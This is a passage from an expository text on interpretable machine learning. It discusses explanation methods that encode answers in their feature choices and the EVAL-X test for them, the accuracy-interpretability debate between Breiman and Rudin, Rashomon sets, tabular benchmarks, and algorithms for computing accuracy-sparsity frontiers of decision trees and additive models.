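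Because the two networks train together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, if the task is to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, the selector can classify an image as a 7 and then reveal one pixel that it reveals only for 7s. The predictor can then predict the digit from the pixel's position, whether the pixel is black or white. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features never needs more than one. In their experiment, an existing method, L2X, classified 96.0% of digits correctly from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that used whole images.

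The same kind of training can produce explanations that omit a feature even when it determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. When a patient's level of troponin is abnormal, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death, but when the level is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then pass only the chosen one to the predictor. The explanation would then omit the blood test, even though its result determined the choice.

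EVAL-X, a test for hidden codes, replaces the predictor with one that never trained alongside the selector. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input. The positions of the visible pixels therefore carry no information about the digit, so the new predictor has to learn from their values. An analyst then gives it the features that the selector chose and measures its accuracy. Training a new predictor on the selector's choices would not work, because it could learn the code too.

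Jethani and colleagues applied the test to two existing methods, L2X and INVASE, and to two of their own, REAL-X and BASE-X. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections from the start, while BASE-X, a comparison method, trains both networks together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
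| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy of 11.4% is barely better than guessing among ten digits. This figure may understate how much one pixel reveals about the digit, because EVAL-X would almost never have seen an image with only one visible pixel during training, but no pixel's value could identify 96% of digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, the accuracy of L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

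Tests that use language models in place of people can be gamed in a similar way. *ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop the models from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with. They recommend including a baseline like this whenever a test hides the class names.

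### The same models on different frontiers

Among the digit methods, L2X dominates REAL-X when accuracy is measured with each method's own predictor, because L2X is more accurate and uses fewer pixels. When accuracy is measured with EVAL-X instead, REAL-X is far more accurate but still uses more pixels, so neither dominates the other.

In the apartment experiments, the four versions of the model were about equally accurate, so only the most interpretable ones belong on the frontier. If interpretability is measured by number of features, both two-feature versions qualify, whether or not their coefficients are visible. If it is measured by how well people could predict the model's output, only the two-feature version with visible coefficients qualifies. But the versions with hidden coefficients are the most interpretable if the measure is how far people corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom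 apartment without a warning. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch the model's worst mistakes would have to test the officers on such mistakes, since a frontier based on leaf counts might leave out the model that helps them most.

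## How much accuracy interpretability costs

Once the bank has chosen a measure of interpretability, it has to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. For the kind of records a bank keeps, most of the evidence supports the view that a carefully built simple model predicts about as well as any other. The case is much weaker for images and text. Researchers have disagreed about the general answer since at least 2001, and some hold that the most accurate models are usually complex.

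### The Occam dilemma

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Breiman had worked on both simple and complex methods, as a co-author of CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and as the inventor of random forests. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees that vote on the prediction. Each tree is grown with some randomness in which features it can use.

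Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can easily trace how 100 trees arrived at a vote. The evidence came from ten data sets, but the table omits one on which both methods made almost no errors.

| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Gap in percentage points |
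|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 1.1 |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 5.5% | 5.7 |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% | 6.2 |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 8.4 |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9 |

The forest was more accurate every time, by one to eleven percentage points. Breiman concluded that it was best to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

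Breiman knew how useful a readable tree could be. In a study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts, one question in the tree was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman showed the tree to the state's judges without commenting on this, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another that District N had been dragging its feet.

### The argument from larger classes

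In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a chart of the trade-off in a call for research on explainable AI. The chart placed machine learning methods along a smooth curve, with the less explainable ones performing better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had units. Nobody could use it to work out whether using a decision tree lowers accuracy by one percentage point or 20. Rudin also doubts that it would be fair to compare a tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

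Even the order of the methods is open to question. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a university announcement of a user study, reports that algorithms fell into three groups by explainability rather than along a continuous curve. An algorithm that is interpretable in theory was not necessarily explainable to users.

There is a better argument for expecting a trade-off, and it needs no data. Let F₁ be a simple class of models, such as trees with at most five leaves, and let F₂ be a larger class that contains it, such as trees with at most 40. With L(f) for the error of model f on all cases that might come up,

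min L(f) over F₂ ≤ min L(f) over F₁

Restricting a class of models can never lower its best achievable loss, because every model in the restricted class F₁ is also in the full class F₂.

This is correct, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, and the difference can be zero. It also compares the best model in each class, which an analyst with a limited number of records can't identify. The analyst can only choose the model in each class that looks best on those records, and the inequality can reverse for the chosen models.

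### Why a simpler model can win on new data

Suppose that 30% of a group of loan applicants default, and that nothing in the bank's records helps predict which ones. A tree that puts the whole group in one leaf predicts repayment for everyone and is wrong for 30% of new applicants in the group, and no model using those records can do better.

A larger tree splits the group into leaves that each contain three past applicants, and predicts whatever happened to most of them. By chance, at least two of the three defaulted in 21.6% of the leaves. There the tree predicts default, which will be wrong for 70% of new applicants. Its overall error on new applicants is

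0.784 × 30% + 0.216 × 70% = 38.6%

On the past applicants, however, the larger tree is wrong only 21% of the time, because it is fitted closely to their particular outcomes. Its error rate is nine percentage points lower than the one-leaf tree's on those applicants, but almost nine points higher on new ones.

More data would reduce the damage. With 31 past applicants in each leaf, most applicants in nearly every leaf will have repaid, and the larger tree's error falls to 30.4%. Less noise, meaning less variation in outcomes that the recorded features can't explain, would also help. If only 10% of the group defaulted, leaves of three applicants would give an error of 12.2%, compared with the best possible 10%. Choosing a simple model therefore helps accuracy most when records are few and outcomes are noisy.

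Complex methods can also protect against overfitting. A random forest averages out many chance patterns in the data by combining the predictions of its trees. In Breiman's tests, it beat a single tree by 8.4 percentage points on the glass data, which had only 214 samples. Limited data can therefore explain why a simple model sometimes wins, but it isn't a reason to expect a simple model to match a well-tuned complex one.

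### Rudin's challenge

In a 2018 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of past arrests, rather than raw pixels or sound. On such data, Rudin says, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks or random forests and much simpler methods.

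One example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use widely, needs more than 130 pieces of information. A machine learning method called CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
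- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The interpretable model predicts no arrest for everyone else. It and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward County data. This shows that COMPAS's extra information added little accuracy, but COMPAS is a poor stand-in for the best black box because experts designed it by hand rather than training it with machine learning. Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones at this task.

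A model that needs fewer inputs can also reduce data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance. An accuracy test on clean data would not show this difference.

In some projects, being able to read the models improved accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data produced much larger gains, and the most accurate models from this process were sparse. An analyst could also use a simple model to clean the data and then deploy a complex one, which would benefit from the same corrections. By Rudin's account, though, the complex model would have added almost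 nothing by then.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives two reasons why Breiman saw a larger conflict. First, Breiman's simple models were mostly linear formulas and CART trees. In a linear formula, risk has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas the real risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model can follow that pattern. It adds up one curve per feature,

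score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

and a person can look at each curve separately to see what the feature contributes.

Second, CART uses rules of thumb to add and remove questions instead of searching for the best tree as a whole. Computers in 1984 could hardly have done more, but newer algorithms can find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes. Breiman's B for prediction therefore applies to CART rather than to decision trees in general, and a more accurate tree of the same size may have existed for each of the data sets.

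It is unclear how much of the gap in Breiman's table would disappear with modern trees, but some of it must remain if the tree also has to be small. The letters data have 26 classes, so a tree with fewer than 26 leaves could not predict every letter.

Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, raised a version of Rudin's objection in his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that all models using between 27 and 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data, and that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In a 2025 paper, Rudin argues that such results are the norm for noisy data.

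### From noise to a simple model

Rudin and several colleagues have tried to explain mathematically why simple models do so well, starting from another of Breiman's observations. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear formula, and Breiman noted that many of these formulas usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each suggests that a different set of variables matters. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people tell different stories about the same crime.

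Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into a definition. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest such loss. For a tolerance θ that the analyst chooses, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole model class. For a finite class, it is the share of models that are nearly as good as the best.

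We can treat the errors of the seven loan trees as training errors, the lowest of which is 11%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains E, F and G, so the ratio is 3/7, and the simplest tree in the set has 12 leaves. With a tolerance of four points, the set also contains B and D, so the ratio rises to 5/7, and the simplest tree has five leaves.

The larger and more varied the set of models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that noise is a reason for the set to be large.

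In the first step, noise makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and someone then flips each yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 20%. The model now appears to be wrong in 26% of cases, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. In the second step, this extra variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. The larger loan tree had this problem when it was fitted with leaves of three applicants.

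The third step depends on the analyst, who notices the problem in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. To imitate this, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the chosen trees became shallower.

The fourth step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. As trees get deeper, the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. Across 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. An analyst who has moved to a simpler class therefore has a larger share of good models to choose from, and may find an even simpler one among them.

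Noise also has a more direct effect, which takes one line of algebra to show. If each outcome flips with probability ρ (below one half), a model with true error e appears to have the error

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 20%, models with errors of 10% and 15% appear to have errors of 26% and 29%, so a five-point gap shrinks to three. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy. A five-point gap would shrink to 4.2 points at the lower figure and to just over one point at the higher.

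Whether this reduces the accuracy actually lost by choosing an interpretable model depends on where the noise comes from. If a borrower defaults because of an unforeseeable accident, no model could have predicted it, and the smaller gap is the real one. But if a clerk recorded a repaid loan as a default, the more accurate model's correct prediction is counted as an error. The true gap is then still five points, even though the gap measured on the noisy test data is three.

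### What the theorem assumes

None of this yet proves that a simple model is in the Rashomon set. The 2019 paper has a theorem for that. Let F₁ again be a simple class inside a complex class F₂. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- Models that are close together have similar losses. Precisely, there is a constant K such that if two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d.
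- Every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has a model from F₁ within a distance δ.

If the Rashomon set, viewed as a region of space, has room for B non-overlapping balls of radius δ, it contains at least B simple models, because each ball contains at least one. By the same theorem, the training and test losses of these models are likely to be close, within a margin that depends on the complexity of the simple class and the amount of data.

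Either assumption can fail. If the simple models all lie in one region of the complex class, the Rashomon set may contain none of them. If the loss can jump, a simple model can be very close to an excellent complex one and still perform badly. The error rate can jump, since a tiny change in an applicant's score can flip the prediction from repayment to default. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data sets people use in practice.

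The second assumption, that simple models are close to good complex ones, also matters more to the argument than the size of the Rashomon set. It implies that some simple model is within δ of the best complex model, so the simple model's loss is at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is below the tolerance, that simple model is in the Rashomon set, however few other models are. A large set only guarantees more simple models to choose from.

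Semenova and colleagues have another result in which size matters more. They suppose that the simple class is a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of the complex models are nearly optimal, 459 random draws have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But they call this example artificial, since nobody chooses a simple class at random. The ratios they later measured were also far below 1%. Among decision trees of depth seven, they counted a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷% as large, and at that ratio the same calculation would require more than 10³⁹ draws.

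The measured ratios were still informative when compared with each other. Semenova and colleagues trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 data sets. Where the ratio was largest, all five performed similarly and did about as well on test data as in training. They found no data set with both a large ratio and large differences between methods, though the methods sometimes also performed similarly when the ratio was small. They suggest that when very different methods score about the same, an analyst should take it as a sign, though not proof, that searching for a simple model is worthwhile.

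However, these experiments used a loose standard for "similar." The tolerance was five percentage points, and two methods' results counted as similar if they were within about five points of each other. By that standard, the single tree and the forest in Breiman's table performed alike on four of the nine data sets, including breast cancer, where the tree made twice as many mistakes as the forest, a difference that would matter to a hospital. The theorem shows that a simple model can come within the tolerance, but how much accuracy that model may lose depends on the tolerance chosen.

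The fourth step of the 2023 argument has a similar limit. Semenova and colleagues prove that shallower trees have larger Rashomon ratios, provided that in every leaf of every tree in the set, correctly classified training cases outnumber incorrect ones by at least θ times the size of the whole data set. With a tolerance θ of five percentage points, each leaf therefore needs at least 5% of the data. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, which would need 160% of the data, so at this tolerance the proof can't cover trees deeper than four questions. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than tight theoretical bounds do.

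Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, is tiny when a complicated function determines the labels with no noise. A black box is such a function, so a simple model trained to imitate one will usually lose accuracy as an imitation, even if a simple model trained on the real outcomes would have predicted them as well as the black box does.

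### Tests on tabular data

Tabular data have a row for each case and a column for each feature. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a competition that became a well-known test of the trade-off on such data. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven kinds of model on the same data, which have 23 features.

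| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

Boosted trees are a sequence of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two classes. The most accurate model, the additive risk model, is interpretable. It groups related features, such as those about missed payments, into small models and combines their scores. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds.

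The differences are mostly smaller than the variation between test runs, so the table doesn't show that the additive model is the best, nor does it rule out a true difference of one percentage point in either direction. A lender that handles a million applications a year would make 10,000 more mistakes with a model that was one point less accurate. A loss of accuracy too small for researchers to detect can still matter to a large operator, although a large operator also has enough data to measure it.

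Models with similar accuracy can still treat people differently. Two models that are each wrong about 28% of applicants could disagree about as many as 56% of them. On the FICO data, boosted trees relied most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, while logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit the applicant had used. A clear reason for refusing an applicant may therefore reflect a quirk of the chosen model that an equally accurate model would not share. Rudin (2018) sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them without losing accuracy.

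FICO is only one data set, but broader comparisons give similar results. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. The importance of the remaining 10% depends on the task. If guessing gives an error of 50% and a complex model reduces it to 20%, a simple model that achieves 90% of that reduction has an error of 23%.

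In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated the predictions of newer interpretable models and the charts they produce. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data, and single out generalised additive models as powerful interpretable models. The word "strict" matters because a trade-off can be absent on average and still appear on a particular data set.

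Interpretable models are most likely to lose accuracy where features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by complicated interactions between features, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when data sets are small. Suppose that a loan is risky if exactly one of two facts is true of the applicant, and that all four combinations are equally common. An additive model scores each fact separately and adds the scores, so it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A tree with four leaves, which is also interpretable, can classify all four correctly. An operator who tried only the additive model would therefore overestimate how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices.

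If the outcome instead depended on whether an odd number of ten facts were true, a decision tree would need 1,024 leaves to be right every time, even though the rule fits in one sentence. Whether an analyst finds a simple model can therefore depend on which kinds of model they consider.

Sometimes interpretability increases computing time rather than reducing accuracy. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Among their 16 interpretable methods, the best at predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Both can produce models that are hard to read, since a formula can be long and an additive model can have dozens of curves. In a 2018 paper, Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing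 and expert work, but argues that for high-stakes decisions this costs less than a flawed model would.

### Newer black boxes

Black-box methods for tabular data have also improved since Breiman's forests. Boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on such data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, so a fair test has to include them. The FICO comparison included boosted trees, which scored slightly below logistic regression. It did not include a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a neural network trained on many artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training.

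Noise limits how far any such model could pull ahead, because if the recorded features lack the information needed to predict part of the outcome, no algorithm can predict that part. Rudin says that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because none is possible. Newer black boxes can widen the gap only where earlier models, both simple and complex, missed a real pattern. On the FICO data, six very different methods scored between 72% and 74%, which suggests that there was little left to find, though all six could have missed the same pattern.

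Rudin and colleagues add that researchers have had to assemble special collections of "hard" tables, because tables on which algorithms perform differently are uncommon. An average over such a collection would exaggerate the accuracy gap an operator should expect on an ordinary table. But an operator whose data resemble the hard tables could lose a lot of accuracy by choosing a simple model on principle.

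Critics can also object that these comparisons give both models the same features. A black box might use a loan officer's notes or an applicant's full transaction history, but someone must first turn these into a few meaningful columns for a seven-leaf tree. If that step discards useful information, both models in the comparison will be less accurate than a black box trained on the raw data, and the results won't show this loss. Rudin would answer that turning raw data into meaningful features is a normal part of the work, and that readable models help people do it well. Neither side can settle this without testing a model on the raw data.

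Rudin and colleagues advise operators to measure directly how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model. The analyst first trains black boxes to see what accuracy is possible, then tries to match it with modern interpretable methods. They recommend starting with a sparse additive model, because good trees are harder to find. In a 2018 paper, Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This would at least show the public how much accuracy was gained in exchange for the secrecy or complexity.

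### Images and text

Rudin's 2025 paper restricts the argument to noisy problems. Whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, whereas whether a photograph contains a chair is already settled. When labels are certain, there may be few models with nearly equal accuracy and no simple one among them. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in computer vision and language.

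Noise can't be the whole explanation, however. Handwritten digits are not noisy, yet Rudin and colleagues report that almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of them, because the classes are far apart. This has limits, since Breiman's single tree misread 17.1% of a different set of digits. Some prediction problems that use images are also noisy. A chest X-ray might help to predict whether a patient will be alive in five years, but the outcome will also depend on many things the X-ray doesn't show.

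The theorem's second assumption, that a simple model is close to at least one of the near-equal networks, helps explain why images are still difficult. There may be many such networks for the X-ray task, but a rule list about individual pixels is unlikely to be close to any of them, because a pixel has no meaning by itself and the same lung can appear a few pixels to the left in the next image. In a loan table, by contrast, each column means something. Text has the same difficulty as images, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a short rule list cannot summarise a contract.

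Rudin replies that interpretability needs a different definition for images, since sparsity in pixels makes no sense. A network can be built to compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a known species of bird, and Rudin's 2018 paper reports that such networks came close to the accuracy of the original networks. But while a person can see which bird's head the network used for comparison, they can't follow how it judged the two heads to be alike. The accuracy gap is smaller partly because this definition requires less interpretability than a seven-leaf tree provides.

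Rudin and colleagues still want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, but they allow three exceptions. The first is for models that are always right, and their example is finding lesions in medical images. The second is for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as tracing the outline of an organ in a scan. The third is for tasks where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model, which currently include most of what large language models do.

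## How the frontier is computed

The bank's analyst could find the frontier among seven decision trees by comparing them in pairs, but real searches rarely start from such a short list. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees for a table with ten yes-or-no features and trees at most four questions deep. An analyst therefore needs an algorithm that finds the good trees without checking all the others, and must first decide what it should return.

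### A price on each leaf

Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number, which an ordinary optimisation algorithm can then minimise. For decision trees the usual choice is

score = error + λ × leaves

The analyst sets λ (lambda), the penalty added to a tree's score for each leaf. With error in percentage points and λ at 0.5, two extra leaves lower the score if they remove more than one point of error. The algorithm returns the tree with the lowest score. For the seven loan trees, the tree it returns depends on λ as follows.

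| λ | Tree with the lowest score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.036 | F (40 leaves, 11% error) |
| 0.036 to 0.43 | E (12 leaves, 12% error) |
| 0.43 to 1.67 | B (5 leaves, 15% error) |
| Above 1.67 | A (2 leaves, 20% error) |

Each boundary is the value of λ at which two trees tie. F has 28 more leaves than E but one point less error, so it beats E only if 28λ is less than 1.

For any λ above zero, the tree with the lowest score is on the frontier, because a tree that dominated it would score lower still. C and G are not on the frontier, so they can never have the lowest score. D (9 leaves, 14% error) is on the frontier, but it can't have the lowest score either. It beats B only if λ is below 0.25, since it needs four more leaves to remove one point of error. It beats E only if λ is above 0.67, since it has three fewer leaves but two more points of error. No λ meets both conditions. On a chart, D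 lies above the straight line from B to E, which is at 13.3% error at nine leaves, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line.

Missing D matters if the bank wants a single tree of about nine leaves. The bank could instead use B for three-sevenths of its applicants and E for the rest, which would average nine leaves per applicant and give an error of 13.3%, lower than D's 14%. But loan officers would then have to learn both trees, which have 17 leaves in total. The weighted sum for the novel-writing system could miss a compromise between rating and informativeness in the same way.

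The analyst can calculate which values of λ to try by finding where two trees tie. A and F tie at about 0.24, and a run at that value returns E, which beats both. A and E tie at 0.8, and a run there returns B. Three more runs, at the values where neighbouring winners tie, return nothing better, so no λ selects any other tree.

### A limit on leaves

The constraint method holds one objective within a fixed limit and optimises the other. For example, D has the lowest error of the trees with at most nine leaves. Running the search once for every possible limit finds a model at every point on the frontier, including those that scalarisation misses, because each frontier tree is the most accurate one with that many leaves or fewer.

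The method can return a dominated tree when there is a tie. With a limit of 60 leaves, F and G both have the lowest error, and the algorithm might return G, which has more leaves. Choosing the tied tree with the fewest leaves solves this. A single run can also miss a worthwhile improvement just past the limit. A bank that allows 11 leaves gets D and does not find out that a twelfth leaf would have lowered the error by two points.

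### Exact search for decision trees

On real data, finding the best tree for even one value of λ is difficult. Greedy methods such as CART pick the question that helps most at each step and don't reconsider it. This fails when two questions are useful only together, as with the loan that is risky if exactly one of two facts is true. Neither fact alone helps predict the risk, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing either question. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by up to ten on some data sets.

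*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm called GOSDT that finds the best tree exactly. GOSDT takes a table of yes-or-no features, the true outcomes and a value of λ. A numeric feature such as income becomes many yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold between neighbouring values in the data.

GOSDT treats each group of training cases that could reach some point in a tree as a separate problem, and keeps two bounds on the best score for that group. The upper bound comes from stopping there with a single leaf that predicts the most common outcome. The lower bound starts by assuming one leaf and only the unavoidable errors, which occur when cases with identical features have different outcomes. The algorithm then tries each question and adds up the bounds for the two groups it creates. If the best possible result of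 one question is worse than a result that another question already guarantees, the algorithm drops the first question and everything below it. The search ends when the two bounds for the whole data set meet.

These bounds can rule out huge numbers of trees at once. Suppose λ is one percentage point and the search has already found a tree with a score of 17. A half-built tree has four leaves, and the ones it will not split further misclassify 14% of all applicants. Any tree that extends it will score at least 14 + 4 = 18, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, so the algorithm can discard all of them. GOSDT also saves work by solving the problem only once for each group of cases, even when different sequences of questions lead to the same group.

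GOSDT outputs a tree and a proof that no other tree has a lower score on the training data. If the analyst stops the search early, it reports how far its current tree could be from the best one. Lin and colleagues say that it easily handles tens of thousands of cases but works best with a small or medium number of features. GOSDT would never return tree D because it minimises a weighted sum. MurTree, another exact algorithm that Babbar and colleagues describe, uses the constraint method instead. It limits the number of questions and would find D with a limit of eight.

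Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT algorithm is much faster because it searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree. They had found that good trees mostly make greedy choices near the leaves. In their main experiments, trees could be five questions deep. SPLIT considered every combination of questions for the first two levels, assuming a greedy method would fill in the rest, and then replaced the greedy parts of the best of these trees with the best possible ones. On data about bike rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. A simpler variant, LicketySPLIT, usually took about one second.

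The speed-up grows with the number of features. At these settings, doubling the features can multiply the work by about 32 for an exact search, by eight for SPLIT and by four for LicketySPLIT. For very small trees, SPLIT can be slightly slower than GOSDT, but all three finish in about a second.

SPLIT does not guarantee an optimal tree. Its tree can't score worse on the training data than a greedy tree built under the same restrictions, and on some data it scores far better. If two questions near the leaves are useful only together, SPLIT could choose the wrong top levels before finding the pair. In the experiments, the loss in accuracy was negligible.

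### Listing every good tree

Instead of computing one tree for each λ, an analyst can compute the whole Rashomon set, here defined as all trees whose score, rather than error alone, is within a chosen tolerance of the best. This can recover frontier trees that scalarisation misses. At λ = 0.43, B and E both score about 17.2 and D scores 17.9. A tolerance of 5% includes all three and excludes the other four trees, which score above 19. The analyst can then remove any dominated trees.

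Xin and colleagues built TreeFARMS to find every decision tree whose score is within a set tolerance of the best. It first runs GOSDT to find the best score and adds the tolerance to get a threshold. It then repeats the search, discarding a partial tree only if its lower bound is above the threshold. Many trees share the same subtrees and scores, so TreeFARMS stores each shared part once. The result provably includes every tree within the threshold.

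The run took about three seconds on the COMPAS data on repeat arrests, 46 seconds on Monk2, a standard test problem, and 270 seconds on a survey about bar coupons. Monk2 had about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score. A method that samples trees at random found only 488 different trees in 46 seconds, so an analyst relying on sampling would have seen almost none of the options.

The set can also be too large to store. On COMPAS, with a lower penalty per leaf and a tolerance of 15%, it contained about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS can then draw random samples from its compressed list, but a sample may omit the frontier trees.

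RESPLIT, a faster approximation by Babbar and colleagues, cut the time for an analysis based on ten Rashomon sets from 5,564 seconds to 337 on the FICO loan data. In a separate check on the same data, 528 of the 542 trees it returned belonged to the true Rashomon set. On HIV data, only 243 of 460 did, though nearly all the others missed the threshold by less than one percentage point.

### Evolving a population of models

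Exact search depends on bounds derived for a particular kind of model. For other kinds, analysts often use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models, make altered copies of the better ones, and repeat. NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is a widely used version for problems with several objectives.

NSGA-II sorts the population into layers. The first layer is the frontier of the whole population, the second is the frontier of the models that remain, and so on. In a population of the seven loan trees, A, B, D, E and F would form the first layer, and C and G the second. The algorithm keeps whole layers, best first, until one doesn't fit in the remaining places. From that layer, it keeps the models at the two ends and those with the most space around them on the chart. With room for only four trees, it would drop D, which has the closest neighbours, but with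 room for five it would keep D because it never adds the objectives together.

*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) used NSGA-II on generalised additive models. Each candidate was a list of settings that determined whether each feature was left out, fitted with a straight line or fitted with a curve, and how flexible each curve was. The algorithm combined and altered these lists over 50 generations of 80 candidates and tested each candidate by five-fold cross-validation, so a run could require about 20,000 model fits.

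The task was to predict median house values for areas of California from eight features. In five runs with different random seeds, the most accurate evolved model on the frontier had a typical error of $62,000 to $68,000. The comparison model, which had a curve for every feature, had an error of $65,000 to $72,000. The evolved model was more accurate and had a lower complexity score in every run, so it dominated the comparison model. A compromise model from the middle of the frontier was much simpler than both, but it was more accurate than the comparison model in only two of the five runs.

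The complexity score was itself a weighted sum, with 70% of the weight on the width of the model's confidence intervals and 30% on the share of features in use. The search could therefore miss some good combinations of interval width and feature share, as scalarisation misses D. Interval width is also an unusual measure of interpretability, since it reflects uncertainty about a curve rather than how easy the curve is to read.

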